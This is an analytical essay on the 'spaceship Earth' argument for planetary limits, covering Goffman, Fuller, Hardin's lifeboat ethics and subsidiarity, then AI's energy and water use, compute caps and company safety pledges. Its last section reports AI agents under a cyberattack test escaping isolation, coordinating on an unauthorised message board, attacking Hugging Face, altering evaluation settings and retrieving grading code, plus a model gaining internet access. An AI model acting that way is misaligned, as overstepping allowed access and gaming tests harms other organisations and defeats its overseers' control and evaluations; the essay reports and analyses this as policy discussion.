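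A binding limit can be useful without covering the whole planet, which counts against the strongest version of the spaceship argument. A coastal state can protect many of its own fish, and the EU has cut emissions without waiting for a world agreement. But a regional limit on carbon dioxide does not solve the free-rider problem, because a steelmaker outside Europe can undercut one that has to buy permits.

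The EU has responded with a charge on the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and some other goods. It applies to imports from January 2026, but importers will not start paying until 2027. They can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. A government outside the EU can therefore collect this money itself by setting its own carbon price, which gives it a reason to act that the governments in the example of 100 countries did not have.

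## Who would be in command: objections about power

Somebody has to set a binding limit and penalize those who break it. Step 4 of the spaceship argument assumes that people can trust an institution to do this. Some critics fear that a world authority would be too strong, while Hardin gave up on the idea because he thought such an authority would always be too weak.

### The ship as a total institution

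Goffman described the total institution in *Asylums* (1961), a book about mental hospitals and similar places. Most people sleep, work and relax in different places, with different people and under different authorities. In a total institution these divisions break down. Goffman's examples included prisons, barracks, monasteries, boarding schools and ships.

Roth applies Goffman's criteria for total institutions to a planet run as a single ship. He argues that such a ship would be the most total institution in history, though he does not claim that anyone is building one. The table compares his imagined ship with the international rules that exist today.

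| Goffman's criterion | Roth's planetary ship | Existing international rules |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier to the outside | Nobody can leave, and there is no harbour | Nobody can leave, but no authority built the barrier |
| One authority over all of life | A central body oversees work, travel, health and consumption | Nearly 200 governments, with separate bodies for separate problems |
| A large group that officials treat alike | Humanity as one vulnerable community | Treaties give rich and poor countries different duties |
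| A daily schedule imposed from above | Detailed instructions for each situation | No schedule for anyone's day |
| A single plan with an official aim | Keeping the planet's stocks in balance | Many goals, most of them voluntary |
| Power to discipline inmates | Constant monitoring and penalties | Almost no power over individuals |

The barrier to leaving is the only feature that the Earth and a locked ward fully share, and it is weak evidence of oppression. A locked ward is oppressive because somebody confines a patient who could live outside it, whereas people could not live outside the Earth under any form of government.

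The lack of an exit matters more if one government rules everybody. Suppose the world has ten independent states, and each has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny within a century. The chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion, so people would almost always have somewhere to flee. If a single world state had the same 10 per cent chance and became a tyranny, they would have nowhere to go. Real tyrannies spread by conquest and imitation, so one in ten billion is far too low. Even so, this is a good argument for having several governments, and it is in tension with the earlier arithmetic about pathogens, in which each additional actor made a disaster more likely.

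Roth's examples of creeping control are schemes that governments run or others have suggested. Around Milan, owners of older, dirtier cars can avoid a driving ban by accepting a mileage limit and installing a black box that records how they drive. Gentle driving earns them extra distance. In 2022 the World Economic Forum published an article about personal carbon allowances, in which software would track each person's emissions. The article treated public acceptance of Covid-19 restrictions as encouraging.

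These are reasonable warnings about surveillance, but the Milan scheme is a regional measure against local air pollution, so it is poor evidence about planetary authority. Governments can also limit carbon without monitoring drivers. If they charge for it where fuel leaves a mine, refinery or port, they need records only from a fairly small number of companies.

Roth also objects that people who want to cure humanity of its "addiction" to growth are part of the humanity they want to treat, like a relative acting as the family's therapist. Every government has this problem, since officials have interests of their own. Countries deal with it, when they do, through elections, courts and a free press. These barely exist at world level, which is a better objection to a world authority than the comparison with an asylum.

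Boulding considered this problem in 1965. He thought that a very large ship might allow much more individual freedom than a small one, including a limited market economy and even democracy, but would still need mechanisms to limit population and conflict. He called the problem of combining such control with freedom "not insoluble, though not yet solved."

### Experts and computers at the controls

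Fuller wrote that the deadlock between hostile governments "will be resolved by the computer" (quoted in Roth). He reasoned that politicians who could not safely give way to a rival could all give way to a machine, and he pointed out that airline passengers sit calmly while instruments land their plane through fog at night.

Passengers can trust an autopilot because they are all going to the same place, but governments disagree about where to go. The remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C, for example, is 150 billion tonnes. An equal division among everyone alive would give each person about 18 tonnes, which comes to about 27 billion tonnes for India and 6 billion for the United States. If countries instead kept their present shares of fossil emissions, India would receive about 12 billion tonnes and the United States about 19 billion. A computer can calculate both divisions but cannot settle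 which is fair.

Höhler's *Spaceship Earth in the Environmental Age, 1960–1990* (2015) follows the image through politics, ecology and science fiction. In Roth's summary, the image combined a fear of scarcity with confidence that science, engineering and systems analysis could manage a closed habitat. Some of the vocabulary came from spacecraft. Anker describes how ecologists worked out the "carrying capacity" of a space cabin, the number of astronauts it could support, and then applied the idea to the Earth.

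An engineer can calculate a spacecraft cabin's capacity by dividing a known supply of oxygen by what each astronaut breathes. The Earth's capacity depends on what people eat, how they farm and what they invent, so it is not a fixed number. Treating it as fixed invites the question of which people are surplus. Höhler found that writers in ecological publications openly discussed mass sterilisation and selective euthanasia. In 1971 Paul Ehrlich and Richard Harriman listed population control among the international controls they thought Spaceship Earth needed.

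Coercion of this kind has happened without a world authority. In 1976 Indira Gandhi's government in India sterilised more than 6 million men, many of them under pressure, while foreign aid donors were urging India to slow its population growth.

Experts have also tried to run a small closed world, and they did badly. From 1991 to 1993 eight people lived in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona that covered a little over a hectare and contained a rainforest, a desert and a coral reef. It cost about 200 million dollars, and leading ecologists advised on it. Viewpoint Magazine reports that soil microbes used up oxygen, which fell by at least a quarter and left the residents weak, and that all the pollinators and 19 of the 25 vertebrate species died. The managers eventually pumped in oxygen from outside.

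This failure is strong evidence against Fuller's hope of operating the planet like a machine. It is much weaker evidence against limits, because stopping a known harm takes less knowledge than running a whole system. Governments could phase out CFCs, for example, without managing the stratosphere.

In 1972 the Club of Rome's founder, Aurelio Peccei, suggested a milder form of expert rule to Maurice Strong, who was running the Stockholm conference. Peccei wanted to rally scientists, economists and a few "enlightened Prime Ministers" who could see humanity as a whole. According to Viewpoint Magazine, scientists from poorer countries disagreed. The Chilean biologist Francesco di Castri urged colleagues to work inside their governments. India's representative, Ashok Parthasarathi, doubted that scientists could change policy by informing the public, because in perhaps 70 member states public opinion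 did not reach the government. These scientists wanted help strengthening their own countries' scientific institutions. A government with its own scientists can question the experts of richer countries, but having them does not make it answerable to its own people.

Computers now do much more to monitor the planet than they did in Fuller's day. Halpern's essay *A Government of Agents* (September 2026) describes a new class of AI platforms. The European Union is building a "digital twin" of the Earth to simulate natural hazards and related human activity. Nvidia sells AI weather forecasts, and Palantir markets simulation software for decisions ranging from food security to battle. Cities in China, Africa and Southeast Asia use management and security systems from Chinese companies.

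Halpern calls the thinking behind these platforms "agentic governance". On this view, planetary systems are permanently in crisis and too complex for human minds, so people should hand many decisions to machines. The machines improve by constant testing, which turns the planet into a laboratory. Halpern worries about accountability. Scientists can try to refute a stated hypothesis, and voters can oppose a policy with a stated aim, but a system that keeps adjusting itself may have no stated hypothesis or aim for anyone to challenge.

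Much of this evidence is advertising, such as Palantir's promise of "AI-powered automation for every decision", and Halpern describes how people imagine these systems as much as what the systems do. A weather forecast alone does not control anyone, but the worry becomes serious when a forecast automatically triggers an action, such as cutting farmers' water in a drought. The farmers would need a person to appeal to. Fuller expected politicians to accept the computer's decisions because it seemed neutral, and the farmers might find automated decisions hard to challenge for the same reason.

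### Hardin's lifeboats

In *Living on a lifeboat*, Hardin (1974) agreed that a ship needs a captain, and concluded that the Earth is not a ship because it has none. He allowed that a committee might conceivably run a ship, but not "bickering tribes" that claimed rights without accepting responsibilities. Without a world government, he thought, each rich nation was in effect a lifeboat, with the poor swimming around it.

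Hardin imagined 50 people in a boat with room for 60 and 100 swimmers asking to come aboard. If the passengers take everyone, the boat sinks: "Complete justice, complete catastrophe." If they take ten, they lose their safety margin and must decide which ten. Hardin would admit nobody. He accepted that this was unjust and told anyone who felt guilty to give up their own seat. He argued that whoever took the seat would feel no such guilt, so guilty people would gradually disappear from the boat.

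Hardin used this image to oppose a proposed world food bank, from which hungry countries could have drawn grain. He argued that rulers who expected a rescue would not store food in good years, and that aid would work like a ratchet. After a bad harvest, hunger would normally push a population back down to what the land could support, but aid would keep it high, and it would grow again until a much larger collapse. He also opposed large-scale immigration, because he thought newcomers would use up land that belonged to current residents' grandchildren.

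His case depended on population projections. He compared 210 million Americans with 210 million people in seven poorer countries, including Pakistan, Thailand and Colombia, whose numbers were growing by 3.3 per cent a year. After 87 years there would be 420 million Americans and 3,540 million people in the seven countries. He admitted that trends can change but thought a change might make matters worse.

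The trends changed in the way Hardin had doubted they would. If the seven countries had kept growing at 3.3 per cent a year, they would now have nearly 1.2 billion people, but they have somewhat under 600 million. Hardin also warned that India was on course for 1.2 billion people by 2001. The census that year counted 1.029 billion, and Indian women now have about two children each. India's wheat harvest is roughly five times what it was in 1974.

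Bangladesh is a harder case for the ratchet. It had a famine in 1974 and received a great deal of food aid afterwards, yet births per woman fell from nearly seven to a little over two. Aid may not have caused the fall, but it plainly did not prevent it. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974 than in the years around it. Many people starved because they had lost wages to the floods and could not afford food at the higher prices, not because the country had outgrown its land.

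Hardin's argument about incentives was stronger. A food bank that helped every government unconditionally could reward those that saved nothing. But insurers face the same problem and respond by setting conditions, such as requiring a working smoke alarm, rather than by refusing cover. Mandle (2004), in *Lifeboat Ethics*, notes that Hardin complained of "slovenly rulers" almost immediately after calling blame irrelevant. Even if the rulers were slovenly, the people who starved would mostly be farm labourers and children who had no say over the grain stores.

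The numbers in Hardin's lifeboat story also make helping look riskier for the rich than it was. Hardin put the cost of America's "Food for Peace" programme at 7.9 billion dollars between 1960 and 1970, about a tenth of 1 per cent of the country's output in those years and too little to endanger it. Immigration could be a much larger burden, but the US population has since grown faster than Hardin assumed, partly through immigration, and income per person has more than doubled.

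In Hardin's lifeboat story, the swimmers come from nowhere and the passengers have done them no harm. Hardin knew that this was untrue of real countries. He called non-Indian Americans "the descendants of thieves" but thought that returning the land would lead to an endless series of older claims. That is a fair reason not to reopen every historical wrong, but it does not excuse harm that is still going on. People in the rich boats emit carbon dioxide into the shared atmosphere, and the damage reaches the swimmers too. Hardin wrote that the spaceship comparison was useful for justifying pollution control, so his lifeboats replace the ship only for food and migration. He still needed common rules for the atmosphere, but he did not propose anyone to make them.

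Hardin's alternative also needed someone in command. He suggested that a country with a stable population might allocate the right to have children. If it admitted 100,000 refugees, it could cut the next year's births from 1.5 million to 1.4 million, and it might give the refugees fewer rights to have children than natives. A government that licensed births would have more power over people's lives than any world body has sought. Viewpoint Magazine calls Hardin a white nationalist. He insisted that his argument concerned only numbers, although he also worried in the essay about growth slowing faster in "the ethnic group presently inside the lifeboat".

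### "Lifeboat" after Artemis II

Roth argues in *From Spaceship to Lifeboat* that Hardin's language is returning. He starts with the astronaut Christina Koch, who flew around the Moon on the Artemis II mission in April 2026 and described the Earth as "this lifeboat hanging undisturbingly in the universe". Roth thinks the word "lifeboat" marks a shift from managing everyone on the planet to selecting who may stay aboard. He also cites a 2022 J.P. Morgan report on "the lifeboat economy" and several academic works that use the image.

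Koch's speech supports the opposite reading. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis II Crew Joyously Back Home in Houston* (2026), she made the remark while explaining how a crew differs from a team. She said that a crew's members sacrifice for one another and are "inescapably, beautifully, dutifully linked", and concluded, "Planet Earth, you are a crew", which excludes nobody. Black Belt News Network (2026) reported the astronauts' remarks as a call for unity. Wall's *This is the inspiring Easter message an Artemis 2 astronaut has* (2026) reports that Koch's crewmate Victor Glover had used the older comparison a week earlier, telling people at home that they were "on a spaceship called Earth".

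In 1970 an explosion crippled Apollo 13, and its crew used the lunar module as a lifeboat. Engineers had designed it to support two people for two days, but the three astronauts survived in it for nearly four days by rationing power and water, and all returned home.

Roth concedes that Koch's remark does not prove any intention to revive Hardin's politics, and claims only a "patterned resonance" with other uses of the word. But collected examples cannot show a trend. Showing one would require counting how often politicians and officials used "lifeboat" and "spaceship" over several decades, and checking what they were arguing for. Roth's warning about what the lifeboat image can justify is sound, and Hardin's essay is enough to support it without the Artemis example.

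### Planetary nationalism

Ward and Stevenson hoped that people who saw themselves as one crew would cooperate. Shoshitaishvili and Sideris argue that awareness of a shared planet can equally lead to rivalry, and they call the result "planetary nationalism". Their main example is the US Space Force, whose introductory material gives its aim as "Space Superiority", meaning freedom of action for American forces in space and the power to deny it to adversaries. They compare this with the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, in which the United States claimed influence over a hemisphere it did not own.

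Other governments and parties have used environmental concern for national ends. Russian officials noted in a 2020 plan that a warmer climate would let them farm more of the country. Jordan Bardella, now president of France's National Rally, said in 2019, "Borders are the environment's greatest ally." In Greenland, warming is making minerals easier to reach, and people close to the Trump administration want to buy or control the territory. Shoshitaishvili and Sideris add that the owners of technology companies have grown closer to nationalist politicians, who are less likely to restrain them than an international regulator.

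They contrast this with the Cold War, when John F. Kennedy and Mikhail Gorbachev spoke of responsibilities to all humanity. They recognise that the contrast is partly one of rhetoric, since the superpowers were also building tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Their examples do not show whether planetary nationalism is growing, but they are enough to refute the idea that people who understand their shared dependence will naturally want common rules. A government that expects to gain from warming may understand the climate well and still demand major concessions before joining a treaty.

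Rivalry is not always harmful. A country that builds wind turbines to avoid importing gas cuts its emissions by as much as one that does so for the good of humanity. Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of the magazine that published their essay, has suggested that nations acting alone may at least all move in the same direction. This is plausible for clean energy, where one country's progress makes equipment cheaper for the rest, but much less so for orbits or Arctic minerals, where whatever one country takes is unavailable to others.

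### Rules without a captain

Roth and Hardin both picture a single central authority in command. Ostrom's polycentric governance divides authority among many bodies, so a bad rule does damage only where it applies, and no one can seize control of everything by capturing one office. But it also lets a powerful actor seek out the friendliest authority, as The Metals Company did when it applied to the United States for a seabed mining permit.

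Jonathan Blake and Nils Gilman try to give such a system an organising principle in *Children of a Modest Star* (2024). They would place each problem with the smallest-scale institution that can handle it effectively. National governments would pass some powers up to planetary bodies and others down to cities and regions. The idea, known as subsidiarity, comes from Catholic social teaching and is also part of European Union law. Applied to some familiar problems, it might work like this:

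| Problem | Smallest scale that could handle it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke from wood stoves | City | Most of the harm stays nearby |
| Overfishing near a coast | Coastal state | It can keep other fleets out |
| Use of a shared river | The countries along it | Upstream use affects those downstream |
| Total carbon dioxide emissions | World | The gas spreads through the whole atmosphere |
| Ways of cutting those emissions | Countries, cities and companies | Costs and needs differ from place to place |
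| Screening orders for dangerous DNA | World for the standard, countries for inspection | A buyer refused in one country can try another |

Limiting a planetary body to the atmosphere largely answers the charge that it would be a total institution, because it would have no say over schools, worship or most of daily life. Carbon is the difficult case, since nearly everything people do releases some. A body that set total emissions and left each country to choose its methods would be far less intrusive than one that gave every person a carbon allowance.

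A weakness of the proposal is that somebody must decide which scale is the smallest that works. Brazil's government could say it can manage the Amazon, while scientists abroad could answer that the forest affects everyone's climate. Whoever settles that dispute holds much of the power that critics fear. In the European Union, the Court of Justice makes the final decision in such disputes, and it has hardly ever struck down a law because the decision belonged at a lower level. States would also have to agree to give up powers, and the largest emitters have the least reason to do so.

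Critics of central command sometimes overlook that individuals and governments already make decisions affecting people who had no say in choosing them. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He may have been right to fear escalation, but neither Ukrainians nor anybody else had chosen him to make that decision. Similarly, people on low-lying islands live with the results of emissions decisions made in Washington and Beijing, where they have no vote.

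The makers of CFCs also thinned the ozone layer without asking anyone, until the Montreal Protocol gave countries that made no CFCs a say. Unlike those aboard Roth's ship, a member can leave the Protocol by giving a year's notice once it has been bound for four years, though none has.

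## The argument applied to artificial intelligence

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), like the makers of CFCs before them, make decisions that affect people who have no say in them. Writers who apply the spaceship framing to AI make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that AI uses up the planet's resources, including electricity, water and the atmosphere's remaining room for carbon dioxide. The other is that AI is a hazard that one company or state could impose on everybody, as a laboratory could by releasing an engineered pathogen.

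### Electricity, water and minerals

AI runs in data centres, large buildings full of computers that use electricity day and night. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. In April 2026 it forecast that they would use 950 by 2030, and in November it raised this to about 1,000, roughly as much as Japan uses in a year. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the agency expects natural gas to supply about 60 per cent of the electricity for American data centres by 2030, coal to supply nearly half in China, and renewable sources to supply about 70 per cent in the European Union.

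Data centres' electricity use rose by 17 per cent in 2025, while the world's total rose by 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. But the industry's carbon dioxide emissions are still small compared with the world's. The IEA projected in April that data centres would emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which is what people now emit in three days.

The strain on electricity supply is much greater where data centres are located. In Ireland, they use more than a fifth of metered electricity. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that companies plan 93 large "AI factories" with a combined capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and that power grids are limiting these projects more than a shortage of chips is.

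Water is also mainly a local problem. Data centres evaporate water for cooling, as do many of the power stations that supply them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023. American farmers withdraw that much for irrigation in about four hours, but a new data centre can still strain the water supply of a dry town that draws on the same aquifer. Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025), in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, warn that AI will probably increase water use in some places where water is already scarce.

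Computers contain gold, tin, tungsten and rare earths. Rising prices should ease shortages of these materials much as they do for copper, but they do far less to prevent pollution from discarded equipment, which can leak lead, mercury and cadmium into soil and water near dumps.

AI has also made some companies' climate promises harder to keep. Google and Microsoft set ambitious targets for 2030. According to *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), Google's emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019, although it had bought more renewable power and improved its efficiency. Microsoft reported a 29 per cent rise since 2020, largely because it was building for AI.

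On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, choosing restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut and three other Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centres. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

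The voters are right about costs in some places. The IEA says a large new customer can raise prices where electricity is short but lower them where there is spare capacity, because the grid's fixed costs are spread over more sales. It makes sense for a town to decide about noise, land and wells. But its vote will not reduce global carbon emissions if the company builds in the next county instead, and it does not protect the town from whatever the AI does.

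### A tenth planetary boundary

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, propose adding AI's heat to the nine planetary boundaries. They argue that every calculation releases heat, that AI agents will soon set other agents to work without human prompting, and that the planet has little room left for more heat. The paper's subtitle refers to a "6.5-Year Countdown".

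They say the world is 0.3°C short of 1.5°C of warming and that warming the climate system by one degree takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so the system can absorb about 1.42 × 10²³ joules more before reaching 1.5°C. The Earth now absorbs more energy from the sun than it sends back into space. This energy imbalance is 1.36 watts per square metre, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. At that rate, the countdown to 1.5°C is 6.5 years.

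This calculation does not include AI. The imbalance comes mainly from greenhouse gases, and Zhu and Zhu hold it constant. They describe the result as the natural course of events without AI, and they call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". Only their "runaway" scenario, in which the limit arrives in four to five years, depends on AI's growth. They do not calculate that scenario, but their other figures make it possible to work out how much heat it would require.

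| Heat | Exajoules a year |
|---|---|
| All data centres in 2025 | 1.7 |
| All data centres in 2030, on the IEA's forecast | 3.6 |
| All the energy people use | About 650 |
| Extra heat needed to shorten 6.5 years to five | About 6,500 |
| Extra heat needed to shorten 6.5 years to four | About 13,600 |
| The Earth's energy imbalance | 21,900 |

AI would have to start releasing, on average, ten times as much heat as all human energy use now to bring the date forward to five years. The 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity that data centres are forecast to use in 2030 would release about 0.0002 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air traps about 2.2 watts per square metre, ten thousand times as much. If data centres kept doubling their electricity use every five years after 2030, their heat would take more than sixty years to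 match today's energy imbalance, and long before then they would need many times the world's present energy supply.

The scenarios are also inconsistent with the equation behind them. Zhu and Zhu add AI's heat to the existing imbalance and subtract whatever AI saves elsewhere. In their "gridlock" scenario, the savings roughly equal the extra heat, so the imbalance should stay the same and warming should reach the limit in 6.5 years. Yet they say warming approaches the limit without crossing it.

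The carbon budget for 1.5°C would run out before that date, so the date is not alarmist. But Zhu and Zhu describe 1.5°C as the point at which ecosystems collapse irreversibly, whereas most climate scientists expect the harm to increase with each fraction of a degree.

A limit on heat would also ignore the carbon dioxide emitted in generating electricity, which can cause far more warming than the heat itself. A gas-fired power station emits about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each kilowatt-hour it generates. Over a century, that carbon dioxide traps well over a hundred times as much heat as a computer releases when it uses the kilowatt-hour. A data centre that runs on solar panels mostly releases energy that the ground would have absorbed anyway. It does far less damage than one that runs on coal, but a limit on heat would treat them alike.

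### Can AI relieve the limits?

Technological optimists reply that AI will save more resources than it uses. The IEA gives this view some support, estimating that well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories and power grids more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035. That is about 3 per cent of final energy consumption and more than three times what all data centres will use in 2030.

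The saving depends on companies adopting these uses, and many have not. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle is a lack of staff with digital skills. The agency also calculates that if AI speeds up economic growth, world energy demand could rise by 1 to 4 per cent by 2035 as a result. That could cancel the whole saving, even without counting the electricity AI uses. The IEA concludes that energy policy and energy technology will matter much more than AI's effect on growth.

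Galaz and colleagues argue instead that AI can improve research on the planet, for instance by finding patterns in freshwater and ocean data that are too complex for older methods. Google DeepMind, an AI company, funded part of their work and employs two of the contributors. They still acknowledge AI's drawbacks, and they treat its long-run effect on emissions as unsettled.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, are more sceptical. In a review they cite, more than 80 per cent of studies judged AI's environmental effects to be positive, but most of those studies looked at one application at a time and ignored its effect on total consumption. For example, an AI system may succeed at finding oil more cheaply, but people then burn that oil.

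The claim that people already have the technology to stop climate change and lack only the will is overstated. It is nearly true of electricity, but steel, cement and long-distance flights still have no cheap clean substitute. An invention that made one cheap would also weaken political resistance, as solar panels did for electricity. AI may well bring such inventions forward, but nobody can say by how many years, and the carbon budget is shrinking in the meantime.

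### The economic alignment problem

O'Neill and colleagues note that nobody has solved the "alignment problem", the difficulty of making AI systems behave as people intend without harmful side effects. They also cite a 2023 survey of computer scientists, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, although about two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The respondents were judging something that has never happened, but they know the technology.

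O'Neill and colleagues argue that the problem is economic as well as technical, because very capable AI developed by companies in an economy whose goal is endless growth will pursue growth too, possibly at humanity's expense. They work in post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should aim for well-being within planetary boundaries rather than a higher gross domestic product. They want AI to aim for enough instead of the maximum, and they define "enough" using the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut". Its inner ring marks people's basic needs and its outer ring marks the planet's limits, much like the inner and outer limits of the Cocoyoc Declaration.

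Taken literally, the argument is weak. Developers train AI systems to predict text and then reward them for completing tasks, not for raising gross domestic product, and a system can go badly wrong while pursuing a very modest task.

The argument about competition is much better. O'Neill and colleagues describe companies in an arms race for profit and market share, and a company in a race has a reason to cut corners on safety even if its managers would prefer to go slower. But a different economic system might not end the race. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and kept a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Governments competing for military advantage could race to build AI in a post-growth economy too.

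### AI as a commons

O'Neill and eight other researchers also wrote *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health* (Creutzig, Denton and colleagues, 2026), which calls for governments to treat AI as a global commons. The paper sorts AI's risks into social, planetary and safety risks and argues that each makes the others worse. For example, AI-generated misinformation can weaken the institutions that are supposed to supervise AI. The paper proposes regulating data, energy and computing power, because all three kinds of risk depend on them, and limiting AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

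AI is not a commons in Ostrom's sense, because a company can easily refuse people access to its model, and one person's use does not leave less for others. People do share the atmosphere that absorbs AI's emissions, and the danger if something goes wrong. Calling AI a commons is closer to Pardo's proposal for the seabed, in that it claims everyone should have a say in AI and a share of the proceeds. That is a reasonable political demand, but Ostrom's evidence about pastures and canals does not show that it would work.

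O'Neill and colleagues suggest two contrasting ways of organising AI governance. One is polycentric governance, which spreads authority among many bodies, and the other is a single international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. A single laboratory would end the race between companies and give inspectors only one site to watch, but anyone who captured it would control the technology.

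Either arrangement needs governments to cooperate, and so far they have done little of that. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) finds that few countries take part in joint assessments of the most serious AI risks. It adds that differences between national rules may let people misuse a dangerous system across borders.

### A cap on energy or computing power

The most concrete proposal from O'Neill and colleagues is a resource cap on either the electricity that data centres use or the computation that AI developers may do (a "compute budget"). They intend it mainly to stop the rebound effect, and the IEA's figures show why they are worried. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. On those figures, they did the equivalent of at least fifteen times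 as much work. Some of the increase came from new users and harder tasks, so the rebound effect does not account for all of it.

A cap would stop total electricity use from rising, however many tasks people found for AI. It would also limit the hazard, because developers have made AI more capable largely by using more computing power. The computing power used to train the leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. A limit on training would slow this growth, and a limit on running the models would restrict how many agents could work at once.

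Governments could also enforce resource limits on AI more easily than most other AI rules. The IEA already tracks the largest data centres by satellite. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and those companies depend on machines from a single Dutch manufacturer, ASML. The CFC industry of the 1980s also had few producers.

The cap would limit electricity use far more reliably than it would limit danger, because efficiency keeps improving. The table shows what would happen if recent trends continued. The first row uses the IEA's estimate, and the second uses O'Neill and colleagues' finding that the size of the smallest model able to pass a difficult test halves every three months.

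| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that a fixed amount of electricity can run | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Size of model needed for the same hard task | 100% | 6% | 0.4% |

If a regulator set a limit just low enough to prevent some dangerous ability, after two years a developer could reach that ability with less than a hundredth of the permitted size. The regulator could keep lowering the limit, but it would soon have to inspect universities and small firms as well as a few giant companies, and the scheme would begin to resemble the surveillance that Roth warns about. Both trends may slow, and the evidence for the second comes from exam-style questions, which are easier for a small model to master than a long and dangerous project. Still, a cap delays the first appearance of an ability but does not prevent it permanently. The delay is valuable if people use it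 to prepare, for example by repairing software that AI could help criminals to attack.

Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, a cap on training comes too late for that model. Its users can run it on their own computers, and no regulator can recall the copies.

A cap would also not bind states that refused to join. If its members used nine tenths of the world's AI electricity, they could control most of the emissions but not most of the danger, because one developer outside the cap may be enough to cause a disaster. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with non-members. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, which has responded by trying to make its own chips.

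O'Neill and colleagues also mention taxes on environmental damage, which would work well for protecting resources but hardly at all for reducing the hazard from AI. Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000 and, with its cooling, draws one kilowatt for four years, or about 35,000 kilowatt-hours in total. Generating that electricity in a gas-fired power station would emit 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate of $190 of damage per tonne, the tax would be $2,660, or 9 per cent of the chip's price. The owner would have a good reason to look for cleaner electricity, but little reason to buy fewer chips.

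Governments do not need a special rule for AI to deal with its emissions. The EU, for example, already requires power stations to hold permits for their emissions and limits the number of permits. As long as that limit is tight, a new European data centre makes permits more expensive without adding to total emissions. The case for a cap on AI in particular therefore has to rest on the danger of the technology.

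### Promises from the companies

The US government has so far relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the commitments are voluntary and that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

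The outside auditors are an improvement on the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which at first let each company assess its own compliance. But the AI companies will be hiring their auditors a month before the standards are due, and will presumably pay them. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that ignores its auditor breaks a promise but no law, and risks less than an American nuclear plant that failed its industry's inspection. The accord also doesn't cover any of the Chinese developers.

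A company can also slow down by itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new model to speed up its own research.

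The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the delay. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but one would expect a small effect when one company in a race pauses and its rivals carry on. Like a country that cuts its emissions alone, Anthropic bears the whole burden of its restraint, while most of the benefit depends on what others do.

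However, the estimate measures only the date. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal or less likely to misbehave, that would reduce the danger even if the model's abilities arrived almost on schedule.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' skill at cyberattacks and believed it had isolated them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of the agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most of them were apparently trying to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading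 code.

The OpenAI case counts against O'Neill and colleagues' idea that the danger comes from teaching AI to pursue growth, because the agents were taking a test. It supports their worry about agents that work with little supervision. It also extends single-actor risk beyond Ward's drunk and Bostrom's few destructive people, because the harm reached another company without anyone at OpenAI having to be malicious or even know what was happening.

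OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Axios reported in August that the company would respond by pausing some of its training for two weeks and rewriting its safety rules. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described its new precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains its leading models without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company must review the evidence that a model is safe before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before releasing it.

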